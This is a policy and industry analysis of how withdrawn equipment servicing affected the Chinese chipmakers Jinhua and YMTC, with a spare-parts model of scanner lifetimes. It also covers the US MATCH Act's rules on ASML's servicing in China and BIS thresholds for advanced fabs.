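Jinhua tried to carry on by looking for equipment in Japan and South Korea, and the Beijing toolmaker Naura kept shipping to it. But in January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Jinhua would have to stop by March because it was running out of imported materials. By January, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent were back in Taiwan. Some had left as soon as the US Justice Department charged Jinhua and UMC with conspiring to obtain trade secrets from the American DRAM maker Micron. Most of the others followed over the next two months, on UMC's advice.

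Jinhua lost its materials and most of the people who knew the process, and either loss might have been enough to halt production. Its scanners can't have been more than about two years old, and five months is a short time for DUV machines to wear out, so the halt is poor evidence of how long scanners last without ASML's servicing.

The fab seems to have stood idle for more than three years. Lu, in *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*, cited a Nikkei Asia report from late 2022 that engineers from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, had arrived to help restart it, this time to make logic chips. Manners (2022), in *Huawei leading China chip dream revival*, also cited Nikkei in reporting that construction had resumed. Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Cleared in U.S. Criminal Trade Secrets Case* (2024) reported Jinhua's acquittal more than five years after the listing,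 too late to help the original project.

Reports from 2026 disagree about Jinhua's condition. Wübbeke (2026), in *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight*, wrote in February that sanctions, patent disputes and isolation had "largely halted its development" and that it lacked meaningful access to customers. Later that year, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* put Jinhua's output at 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, about 90% of it for Huawei, though Tom's Hardware acknowledges that its capacity figures rest largely on anonymous reporting. Both accounts could be partly right, because a fab can make an old type of DRAM for one big buyer without making technical progress. If the Tom's Hardware figures are accurate, Jinhua has reached at least two-thirds of its original target about seven years late.

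Jinhua's 25 nm process very likely needs immersion DUV with repeated exposure, and at tens of thousands of wafers a month those scanners would need regular maintenance. Jinhua must therefore have found someone to service them, but it is not publicly known who.

### YMTC, a factory already in production

YMTC was much better established in October 2022. It made 3D NAND, a type of flash memory that holds more data when its cells are stacked in more layers. YMTC could mass-produce 128-layer chips by 2020, and in the third quarter of 2022 it released one with an estimated 232 layers, matching the leading makers' layer counts, according to TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory’s Efforts at Tech Catch Up may Fizzle* (2022). It had a working fab in Wuhan and in 2020 had broken ground on a second, which Communications Today reported was meant to triple its production capacity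 at a cost of around 100 billion yuan ($15 billion).

In 2020 a YMTC vice-president said that more than 80% of the company's equipment came from the United States and Japan, TechCentral reported. In *Tech War or Phony War?*, Fuller (2023) found that Lam Research alone supplied 46% of the etching machines YMTC bought in 2021.

The US rules of October 2022 restricted equipment for chips above certain technical thresholds and barred American citizens from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. Within days, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam were pulling staff out of YMTC or preparing to, according to Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*, a reprinted Bloomberg story. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reported that dozens of KLA and Lam support staff were leaving. Asia Business Daily's *Due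 to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support* reported that the suppliers also stopped supporting machines already in the fab and suspended new installations.

YMTC also lost some of its own staff. Simon Yang, its chief executive since 2016, had stepped down shortly before the rules came out, and several core process engineers with US citizenship resigned after they took effect. In December the Commerce Department added YMTC to the Entity List.

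One of Bloomberg's sources had expected YMTC to keep some lines running on stockpiled components. Its growth suffered first. The second fab stalled, and YMTC was reportedly cutting up to 10% of its workforce, according to Silicon UK's *Blacklisted China Chip Giant YMTC Cuts ‘Hundreds’ Of Staff*. Pan's *Tech war* reported that YMTC also cancelled up to 70% of its orders from Naura. Naura is Chinese and was free to sell to YMTC, so a weak memory market, or a lack of the American machines needed alongside Naura's, must explain part of that cut. By June 2023, YMTC's chairman was asking foreign suppliers to buy back machines and components it could no longer use, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Chinese Chipmaker Asks Suppliers to Buy Back Banned Gear* (2023).

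YMTC then tried to replace the servicing it had lost. Two people familiar with the work told the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* that the company was getting Chinese toolmakers to produce substitutes for parts in its Lam machines. Those machines periodically need new electrostatic chucks, for example, which hold the wafer in place during etching and deposition. YMTC was also looking for foreign companies outside the United States to maintain its equipment. One of the two people warned that its yields would gradually fall without these efforts.

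In 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, found that YMTC had sustained its output and technical progress for a time but that its machines in Wuhan were now showing signs of age. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*, foreign vendors had completely stopped servicing equipment there, and YMTC would have to take engineers off research to adjust production machines, which would slow the move of each new process into mass production. TechInsights put YMTC's market share below 5% in the second quarter of 2025, down from more than 5% in 2023.

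A year later YMTC was growing quickly. Tom's Hardware put its two Wuhan fabs at about 200,000 wafers a month combined, with a third fab being equipped. Counterpoint Research ranked YMTC third in the world for NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026. Its share of NAND revenue rose from 9% to 14% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The 9% is hard to reconcile with TechInsights' figure of under 5% a few months later, so the two presumably measure different things. YMTC had also kept adding layers to its chips. Its newest have 267 active layers, although most of what it sells has 160 or 232. TrendForce's 2022 warning that YMTC's efforts to catch up might come to nothing now looks wrong.

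### Why one stopped and the other kept going

The effect of a withdrawal depended heavily on how complete the fab was. When a vendor installs a machine, its engineers spend months matching it to neighbouring machines and to the chipmaker's process. Jinhua had reached a twelfth of its planned output and still needed that work on most of its line, while YMTC's first fab had finished it years earlier. Within YMTC, the running fab kept producing and the unfinished one stalled, even though both lost the same suppliers in the same week. This comparison is better than the one between the two companies because both fabs had the same product, owner and sanctions.

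Stocks of parts also helped. Companies had seen what happened to Jinhua, and Huawei went on the Entity List in 2019, so by 2022 Chinese chipmakers had good reason to stockpile them. Nobody has published how many parts YMTC held. Jinhua's pilot line had no time to build a reserve, and materials, which a fab consumes with every wafer, ran short first.

Replacement engineers probably mattered as much as parts. YMTC had developed its own process, so it kept most of the people who understood it even after its American employees left. Jinhua had relied on UMC's expertise and lost it when UMC called its staff home. Criminal charges made the loss worse. A US official told the Financial Times that Taiwanese engineers seemed to fear the legal risks of working at Jinhua, a fear that servicing bans don't normally cause. Engineers from Huawei later helped Jinhua restart.

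YMTC also had more domestic suppliers to turn to. By Fuller's figures, Chinese firms already supplied about a fifth of its etching machines in 2021. State-backed investors gave it $7 billion in early 2023. Almost two years after the 2022 rules, Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools* described steady progress in replacing foreign machines. In 2025, TechInsights still rated Chinese tools well below those of the market leaders.

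The cases are hard to interpret for several other reasons. Fuller argues that Washington licensed equipment sales to China very loosely in the year after October 2022, which would have softened the effect on Chinese chipmakers generally, though TechInsights' finding suggests that YMTC got little help. A slump in memory prices hurt YMTC in 2023, and a shortage lifted every memory maker in 2026, so YMTC's revenue share is a poor guide to the condition of its machines.

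Neither case is a direct test of what happens when a fab loses its lithography engineers. The suppliers that left YMTC make machines for etching, deposition and inspection. 3D NAND relies more on these steps than on fine patterning because it gets its density from stacking memory cells. ASML did leave Jinhua, but the line was about to stop for other reasons. ASML's engineers stayed elsewhere in China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, confirmed on a July earnings call that the company still had employees in Chinese customers' fabs, according to TrendForce.

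### Published estimates of how long scanners last

There is no observed figure for how long EUV machines keep running without ASML's support, because no fab is known to have lost it. Bloomberg's sources gave no number for how "quickly" the machines would stop. The strongest evidence is ASML's own figures for how fast droplet generators and collectors wear in normal service, which suggest that a fab with no spares would lose output within a month or two. How long a well-stocked fab could run depends on how many spares it has, which no chipmaker discloses.

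Estimates for DUV machines are even less reliable. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that ASML's advanced DUV machines in Chinese fabs "may become inoperable next year" if The Hague banned servicing. The article gave no failure rate or figures for spare parts stocks to support this, and it treated machines that print slightly worse as if they had stopped working.

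People also quote a range of 12 to 18 months before Chinese fabs would fail. Its origin is unclear, as are its assumptions about spare parts, the age of the machines and the level of output that would count as failure. Someone could easily arrive at such a range from modest guesses, so its plausibility is weak evidence that anyone measured it.

YMTC offers the closest evidence of how a fleet of immersion scanners would fare without its maker's engineers. Within about three years of the withdrawal, YMTC's machines were showing their age but still making competitive chips. These were mostly etching and deposition machines, though, and YMTC's engineers maintained them with a growing supply of Chinese parts. Scanners could do better because they have no plasma eroding their chamber walls, or worse because they need far tighter alignment, which few people outside ASML can restore.

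### Twenty scanners and thirty spares

A simple calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose a fab has 20 immersion DUV scanners, each of which loses a part it cannot run without twice a year. The fab has 30 spares and can fit them itself, any spare will fix any failure, and no more will arrive. The time *T*, in years, until half the scanners are down is roughly

T = S / (f × N) + ln 2 / f

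where *S* is the number of spares, *N* the number of scanners and *f* the number of critical failures per scanner per year. The first term is the time the stock lasts. Twenty scanners use up 40 parts a year, so 30 spares last nine months. From then on, each failure takes a scanner out for good. With all 20 running, one stops about every nine days; by the time 11 are left, the gap has grown to 17 days. The second term adds up those waits and comes to about four months, so half the fleet is down roughly 13 months after the cutoff.

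Doubling the stock to 60 spares makes it last 18 months. The number of working scanners then falls as quickly as before, and half the scanners are down at 22 months, which gives the fab 70% more time than a stock of 30 would.

| Assumption | Spares last | Half the scanners down after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 spares | 9 months | 13 months |
| 60 spares | 18 months | 22 months |
| 30 spares, and the fab repairs half of its broken parts | 18 months | 26 months |
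| 30 spares, and the fab repairs three-quarters of them | 36 months | 53 months |

Repairs help more than a stockpile of spares because they still help after the spares run out. If a fab can repair half of the parts that break, its spares last twice as long, and once they are gone its scanners fail half as fast. A supplier that can copy a part has the same effect as a workshop that can repair it, which may be why YMTC put so much effort into Chinese copies of Lam's parts.

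The numbers look very different for EUV. A droplet generator that wears out after 1,000 operating hours needs replacing eight or nine times a year, so 20 EUV scanners would use about 175 a year. A stock of 30 generators would last two months. All the scanners would then stop within about six more weeks, because generators wear out on a predictable schedule. The fab would need about 130 generators to keep running for nine months, or fewer if newer ones last longer.

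The example is too favorable to the fab in two ways. Failure rates would probably rise as scheduled maintenance slipped, and the 30 spares are unlikely to match the parts that fail. A fab with ten spare lasers but no wafer-stage motors loses a scanner at the first motor failure. But a fab could make its parts last longer by shutting down some scanners on the first day. Running ten machines instead of 20 would make the same stock last 18 months, at half the output from the start.

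### Stripped machines and independent repair

When a scanner stops because one part has failed, a fab can use its working parts to repair other scanners. How much this helps depends on how failures are spread across kinds of part. If the same component fails in every scanner, swapping parts doesn't help, because no stopped machine has a working one. If failures are spread evenly across four kinds of part, each kind fails only a quarter as often, and the time for half the fleet to stop after the spares run out rises from about four months to 17. In practice the split would be uneven, and the kind that failed most often would set the limit. Allowing for chance, half the scanners in the 30-spare example would be down after roughly 20 months instead of 13.

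Stripping scanners for parts takes labour and reduces precision. Each transplanted module needs alignment and calibration, and some may not run in another machine without the maker's service software. A fab would probably strip its oldest scanners first. DUV owners can also buy used machines for parts, but there is almost no second-hand market for EUV machines.

Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* reported that independent engineers in China, some of them former lithography specialists, already install and calibrate upgrades to older DUV machines without ASML. Calibration is among the skills that a fab cut off from ASML would need most, and these engineers practise it on working production lines. Making a new lens element or laser module would be much harder, and the article doesn't show that anyone in China can do it.

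Overlay, the accuracy with which one layer lines up with the one beneath it, is the hardest thing for these engineers to get right. Simple layers tolerate modest errors, but the repeated exposures that let immersion scanners print the finest features do not. A fab without vendor support would therefore probably lose the ability to make its most advanced chips some time before its scanners stopped, and it could move the less accurate machines to less demanding layers or older products. That earlier loss would matter most to a government trying to hold back AI chips.

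## The MATCH Act and the servicing of China's lithography machines

The American rules that pulled Applied Materials and Lam engineers out of YMTC in October 2022 did not cover most of ASML's staff. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its Dutch and Chinese engineers carried on. Under the MATCH Act, a bill now close to passing in Congress, if the Netherlands did not restrict ASML's servicing in China, the United States would claim the right to license that work itself, whatever the engineer's nationality.

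### How servicing in China came under control

The United States first tried persuasion. In April 2024 Reuters reported that Alan Estevez, then the Commerce Department's head of export controls, would ask the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing some machines in China. The Dutch government was reluctant, and Dick Schoof, then prime minister, said in August that he would weigh ASML's economic interests before restricting the company further.

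The Dutch government has required a licence for ASML's best immersion scanners since 2023. In September 2024 it extended the requirement to two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, for which ASML had previously applied for US licences. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan essay by Amuse on X opposing the act, treats this transfer as proof that allies will align with US controls without a deadline. Dutch licensing also covers spare parts and software for the controlled scanners, which gives Dutch officials some control over repairs. They have exercised that control case by case, and ASML's engineers have kept working in Chinese fabs.

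In December 2025 the Dutch television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that ASML had sold parts to a Chinese buyer with links to the defence industry. ASML said it follows the export rules. The report did not establish that ASML had broken any rule, and parts for older scanners often need no licence. Because the Dutch controls depend mainly on the model of the machine, a buyer that worries Western governments can still get parts if its scanner is old enough. The MATCH Act adds a test based on who owns the fab.

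### What would count as servicing, and in which fabs

The MATCH Act has gone through several versions. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in April, is the fullest statement of what its sponsors wanted. It defines servicing as any work on a machine or component, in person or remote, including installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, fault diagnosis and advice on good maintenance. An ASML specialist in the Netherlands who read an error log from Wuhan and suggested a new setting would be servicing the machine. The House versions use the same definition.

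One of the Senate bill's two restrictions on servicing depends on the type of machine. The bill calls for "countrywide" controls on equipment that China cannot make in sufficient quality or quantity, including every immersion DUV scanner. Selling or servicing this equipment anywhere in China would require a licence, and the policy would be to refuse it. The bill exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and run, such as those of the South Korean memory makers.

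The other restriction depends on the fab. It covers any Chinese-owned fab that makes "advanced-node" chips, which under US rules means roughly logic chips of the 16 nm class and below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and dense DRAM. It also covers every fab, whatever it makes, that belongs to SMIC, China's largest foundry; the memory makers CXMT and YMTC; Huawei; the foundry Hua Hong; or any Chinese maker of chip equipment. Companies that have a joint venture or research agreement with any of these would also fall under the rule. At the covered fabs, the restriction applies to all equipment that the US can regulate, including dry DUV scanners and etching machines. A SMIC fab that made only car chips would therefore lose ASML's engineers.

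*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls the servicing clause the critical part of the bill. China's chipmakers have already bought many scanners from ASML, and they need more from the company than new ones.

### The deadline for allies and the American fallback

Under the Senate bill, the Commerce and State departments would have 60 days from enactment to list the machines and fabs the rules cover. They would meanwhile ask allied governments with toolmakers, chiefly the Dutch and Japanese, to adopt equivalent controls. After 150 days they would have to certify to Congress, for each country, either that it had complied or that diplomacy had failed. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally was taking concrete and verifiable steps.

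If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls itself. It would require an American licence to service covered machines at covered Chinese fabs, and would refuse the applications. The legal basis is an extension of the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. The bill would let Commerce claim jurisdiction over any foreign machine that has any American content or contains a chip presumably designed or made with American tools. This would almost certainly cover every ASML scanner. Commerce could also forbid American suppliers to provide essential components for machines bound for China.

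The first House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), gave officials less discretion than the Senate bill. The American controls would follow unless officials certified that every ally had complied. In the Senate bill, officials must first certify four things: that the ally has not adopted the controls, that they have exhausted diplomacy, that diplomacy failed, and that further delay would materially harm national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute with the Dutch government could decline to certify the last of these. The Senate bill states no consequence if officials certify neither compliance nor failure, so its mandatory fallback depends on the executive branch's judgement.

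### From a ban to a licence

Sponsors began narrowing the bill within weeks. Freifeld reported for Reuters on 16 April that a scaled-back version still restricted immersion DUV scanners throughout China. Another change removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etch tools, which cut deep holes in memory chips at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. In June Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed a longer version as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It gives allies more time and no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, but it would still cover any advanced fab the two companies run in China.

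| Version | Time for allies to comply | Servicing at covered fabs | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| House draft, March 2026 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Licence required, with a policy of denial | After five years |
| Senate bill, April 2026 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | Licence required, with a policy of denial | None |
| House amendment, June 2026 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | Licence required, with no clear policy of denial | After five years |
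| Final defence bill, as reported in early December 2026 | About eight months, by one account | US permission required, with no outright ban | Not yet public |

The most important change concerns servicing. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, a Bloomberg report by Eastland based on unnamed sources, says that the final text would require ASML and other toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines, but would not ban the work. Eastland calls this a small win for the equipment makers. It could turn out to be a large one, because Congress would leave the decision to the Commerce Department, which could approve most applications, refuse them all, attach conditions, or trade approvals for something else.

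The June amendment shows how the concession might mean less than it seems to. It sets a presumption of denial for exports and treats servicing more leniently, but spare parts are exports. If the final law kept this arrangement, Commerce could license an ASML engineer to repair a laser in Shanghai while the rules blocked the replacement module. The amendment would also require officials to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". Because this requirement directly follows a clause that sets the presumption of denial for exports, a strict official could read it as a presumption against servicing too. The negotiators have not yet published the text, so it is unclear whether they have fixed these problems.

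### Where the bill stands in early December 2026

Lawmakers have attached the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version of the MATCH Act on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. The vote was 36 to 8, according to Amuse on X. By mid-July senators planned to put the act in their own defence bill along with two other measures on AI chips, according to Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). On 12 November the chairmen of three House committees publicly asked for the act to stay in the defence bill.

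Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last senior lawmaker whose consent the bill needed, and he gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, noted that Scott had not signalled support before. Eastland reported that the finished defence bill could appear within days. Both chambers must still vote on it and the president must sign it. The White House usually lobbies for final changes at this stage, and Amuse on X mentions reports that it has asked congressional staff to limit the MATCH Act to equipment for advanced chips.

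The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on preventing the MATCH Act from passing, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten intends to raise the bill with Donald Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Congress may have settled the text by then, and UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США*, a summary of Politico's reporting, says that European officials fear they will be too late to influence the vote. Jetten could still ask for lenient enforcement or a veto, though a veto is unlikely over one provision in a defence bill. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said that his government will ask the Trump administration not to enforce the law if it passes.

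If Trump signed the bill in the last week of December, a 150-day deadline would fall in late May 2027 and a 240-day deadline in late August. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an editorial against the bill, says allies would have eight months, which fits either the House deadline or the Senate's with its extension. Either way, American restrictions on Dutch servicing are unlikely to take effect before the summer of 2027, and Chinese fabs can keep ordering parts until then.

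### How many machines, and how much money

Counts of ASML's machines in China differ because some cover only one type. Hindustan Times cites an estimate of at least 340 DUV machines in Chinese fabs, more than twice the number at the end of 2023. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives a figure of "over 300 ASML systems". ASML's head in China said in late 2023 that the company had nearly 1,400 machines there, including measuring tools as well as scanners.

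The figures agree if the 340 are all immersion scanners. ASML makes about 130 of those a year, and since China cannot buy EUV machines, its share of immersion sales must be well above its share of ASML's total sales. If China bought half of them, its fabs would have added close to 200 in three years, which matches the reported doubling. Most of the rest would be dry DUV machines, which ASML has sold in China for decades. The countrywide controls would apply to the few hundred immersion scanners, while dry scanners would lose servicing only in covered fabs.

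Estimates of China's share of ASML's revenue also conflict. Zhang gives 29.1% for 2025 and IO+ gives 33%. ASML usually breaks down its sales of machines by region, so the 33% is very likely China's share of machine sales, and the 29.1% its share of all sales including servicing. If so, the two numbers together give a rough estimate of something ASML does not publish:

- China's share of all sales: 0.291 × €32.7 billion ≈ €9.5 billion
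- China's share of machine sales: 0.33 × €24.5 billion ≈ €8.1 billion
- The difference, for servicing and upgrades in China: about €1.4 billion

By this estimate, China accounted for about a sixth of ASML's servicing sales in 2025, or 4% to 5% of the company's total sales. Because the 33% figure is rounded, the estimate could be off by more than €100 million either way.

This casts doubt on a figure that opponents of the bill often quote. IO+ reports that Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15% and its operating income by 16 to 17%. On 2025 sales, a 14 to 15% loss would be nearly €5 billion, more than three times what ASML seems to earn from servicing in China. The estimate makes more sense for the whole bill, including lost sales of immersion scanners. ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its sales in 2026,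 so a 14 to 15% loss would mean losing nearly three-quarters of its business there. Either Dassen was speaking about the whole bill, or the figure came from someone else and was later attributed to him.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) cites a larger figure from the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* of up to $9 billion (about €8 billion) in sales at risk. That is nearly everything China spent on new ASML machines in 2025, and is best read as an upper limit.

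A licence requirement for servicing alone would therefore cost ASML little for a company of its size, and ASML could move some of its engineers to customers elsewhere. A Chinese fab would lose much more from the same rule, which is why the bill's supporters see servicing as attractive leverage.

### The case for controlling servicing

FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, calls DUV scanners the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain because they need constant servicing from the engineers who build them. It argues that ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. That is slower than the 12 to 18 months others quote, and it fits better with how long YMTC kept operating after its American suppliers left.

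Stockpiling strengthens the argument for restricting servicing. China accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A congressional investigation found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new scanners would therefore do little before the end of the decade, but the stockpiled machines still need someone to install them, match them to the rest of the line and keep them in tolerance.

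Installation may be the bigger weakness, since the fab that stalled when YMTC's suppliers left was the unfinished one. If much of China's stockpile is still in crates or half-installed when the restrictions begin, a refusal to service those machines could leave them unusable. But the bill allows months for diplomacy, during which ASML's engineers could install machines and the fabs could stock up on spare parts. Officials who extended the deadline would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling, but no comparable requirement applies in the first 150 or 240 days. In the earlier example of 20 immersion scanners, 30 extra spares gave the fab nine more months, and a large chipmaker could order that many well within the deadline.

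A fab without servicing would probably lose its most precise work first, and SMIC has little precision to spare. It makes processors for Huawei by repeated exposure on immersion scanners, and industry insiders put its yield, the share of usable chips on a wafer, at about 40%, against a usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times. A small loss of alignment could lower that yield until the chips were hardly worth making, while the same scanner could still print 28 nm chips acceptably. This is an inference from how the process works, as nobody has published data on it for SMIC.

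The bill's sponsors also want fairness for American companies. Senator Pete Ricketts complains that American companies lose Chinese sales to allied rivals. An allied rule on servicing would put ASML's engineers under the same limits as engineers at American companies, but it would not bring back any business for American suppliers.

### Sovereignty and retaliation

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports that The Hague considers the bill's reach over ASML's business in China unacceptable between partners. "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven," Sjoerdsma said, referring to the town where ASML has its headquarters. Jetten called the bill careless and unnecessary, since rules already exist. The Dutch want to continue to restrict servicing by licensing it case by case, and the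 softened version of the bill would have Washington do something fairly similar.

Other Europeans have taken the Dutch side. The Lithuanian report *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją* (tv3.lt), on a meeting of EU trade ministers, quotes Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič as saying that allies should coordinate their controls rather than impose them on one another. France's trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said the EU would respond if companies such as ASML suffered. ASML's German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf might also have to follow the American rules.

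A different argument, from Amuse on X, is that the MATCH Act would limit a president's ability to bargain. Suppose Jetten offered to immediately stop servicing the best scanners at several advanced Chinese fabs, and to let Americans check, in return for lighter rules on older fabs. A president might reasonably prefer that to a wider restriction that took effect months later, but under the Act could accept it only if the Dutch rules had the same practical effect as the American ones. This was a good objection to the early versions of the bill. It is much weaker if the final law leaves servicing licences to the Commerce Department, though the test of equivalent effect might still apply to sales of new machines.

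China has denounced the bill as "technological terrorism", and it has ways to respond, some of which it used in 2025. That year it suspended new export controls on rare earths and allowed chip exports to resume from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose parts are common in cars. In return, Washington suspended for twelve months a rule that extended its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. Beijing could also put pressure on ASML's supply, because scanners contain rare-earth magnets in the motors that move the wafer.

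ASML's staff and subsidiary in China would be even more exposed. A 2021 Chinese law forbids companies and individuals to help carry out discriminatory foreign sanctions, and lets the Chinese firms they harm sue for damages. In 2026 Beijing added decrees against foreign laws that apply beyond their own country's territory. ASML could therefore break Chinese law if it refused a repair in Shanghai because Washington had denied a licence. Beijing has used such powers sparingly against firms it needs, and it needs ASML. But if ASML could no longer help Chinese fabs, Beijing would have less to lose by punishing it.

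### Memory chips and older chips

China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Hindustan Times warns that a ban on new DUV machines would keep China from expanding production of these chips and of older kinds of memory, just as buyers are counting on Chinese supply to bring down soaring memory prices. Refusing to service machines could do more harm, because it would also reduce existing output. YMTC and CXMT would be among the first targets.

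How serious this would be depends on which machines Commerce agreed to license. If it allowed repairs on lines that make car chips and old memory but refused them on advanced lines, most of the supply would continue. However, one immersion scanner can do both kinds of work. A fab could use its licensed machines for simple layers of ordinary chips one month and for repeated exposures of an AI processor the next. The White House request to spare older production has the same problem.

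Memory is a harder case because the same companies make both ordinary and advanced chips. Most of what YMTC sells is above the American threshold of 128 layers, so a rule that spared only older memory would spare little of its output. In a shortage, such a rule would probably raise prices for Western buyers of phones and computers too, at least until South Korean and American memory makers could add capacity.

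### Would a cutoff speed up Chinese scanners?

Dassen argued in October that the bill would hasten China's development of competing technology, and the Dutch government says the same. The broad trend seems to support them: Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sold in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to estimates by the broker Bernstein. But this growth took place before any MATCH Act, under the 2022 controls and with heavy state funding, and the figure covers all kinds of equipment, of which lithography has been the hardest to replace.

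Chinese-made immersion scanners are still at an early stage. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the country's established scanner maker, has worked on a 28 nm immersion model for years without any public sign of volume use. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from a younger Shanghai firm, Yuliangsheng. The machine was designed for 28 nm chips, though SMIC hoped to reach 7 nm with repeated exposure, and production use did not seem likely before 2027. Printing a pattern in a trial is much easier than holding alignment on thousands of wafers a day.

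The Senate bill counts Chinese equipment as a real alternative only if China makes enough to meet 75% of demand in the countries the bill restricts, and if chipmakers elsewhere would be as willing to use it as the market leader's product. China has been buying an estimated 65 or so immersion scanners a year, so Chinese makers would have to deliver about 50 a year of ASML's quality. No public information suggests that Yuliangsheng or its rivals are close to that.

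A servicing cutoff could still help Chinese scanner makers gain experience in real production. They have had little so far, since Chinese chipmakers have preferred ASML's machines because they work. A fab that could no longer get its ASML scanners repaired would have a strong reason to accept an inferior Chinese machine and help improve it. This effect is plausible, but developing a good scanner would probably take several years, and the fabs would lose output in the meantime.

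Substitutes for the servicing would come sooner. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times, expects that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company with ambitions in lithography. Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff, take scanners apart and mine their data. One pseudonymous source is weak evidence for such a specific forecast, but the general idea fits what China's independent engineers and YMTC's parts suppliers already do. ASML's Chinese engineers, who know the machines better than almost anyone, would be looking for work as soon as the restrictions began. A licensing system that approved some repairs would slow this down, because ASML would keep its staff and Chinese chipmakers would have less reason to find replacements.

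The argument is weak for EUV because ASML has never sold an EUV scanner to China. Chinese firms already have a strong incentive to build their own, and losing DUV servicing would add little to it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for that was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML needed nearly two decades to get from a prototype to volume production, but China could move faster because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have done it before. Until it has its own EUV machines, China would have to make its AI chips with the DUV scanners it already owns, so maintaining them matters more than it would if a Chinese EUV machine were nearly ready.

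## Existing rules that tie support to what a factory makes

The MATCH Act would tighten a condition that US law has placed on Chinese fabs since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, sorts fabs in China by what they make. A fab that makes chips above certain technical thresholds needs US permission for equipment, parts and some kinds of help, while a fab below them can get most of these without it. This section describes how suppliers learn what a fab makes, and how a customer deceived the world's largest foundry about what the foundry was making.

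### Where the line falls

A fab counts as advanced if it makes chips that meet any of the descriptions in BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, which stood as follows in August 2026:

| Kind of chip | Above the threshold if the chip has |
|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors, or a process of the 16/14 nm class or smaller |
| NAND flash | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM | A memory cell smaller than 0.0026 µm², or more than 0.20 gigabits per mm², or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

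Non-planar transistors stand up from the silicon as fins or stacked sheets, and chipmakers adopted them at around 16 nm. BIS ties "16/14 nm" to a range in a 2016 industry roadmap. Through-silicon vias are vertical connections through a die. Memory makers use thousands of them to stack DRAM into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator.

These are all physical features, so outsiders can check most fabs against the thresholds once their chips are on sale. A laboratory can buy a chip, cut through it, and count the layers or measure a cell.

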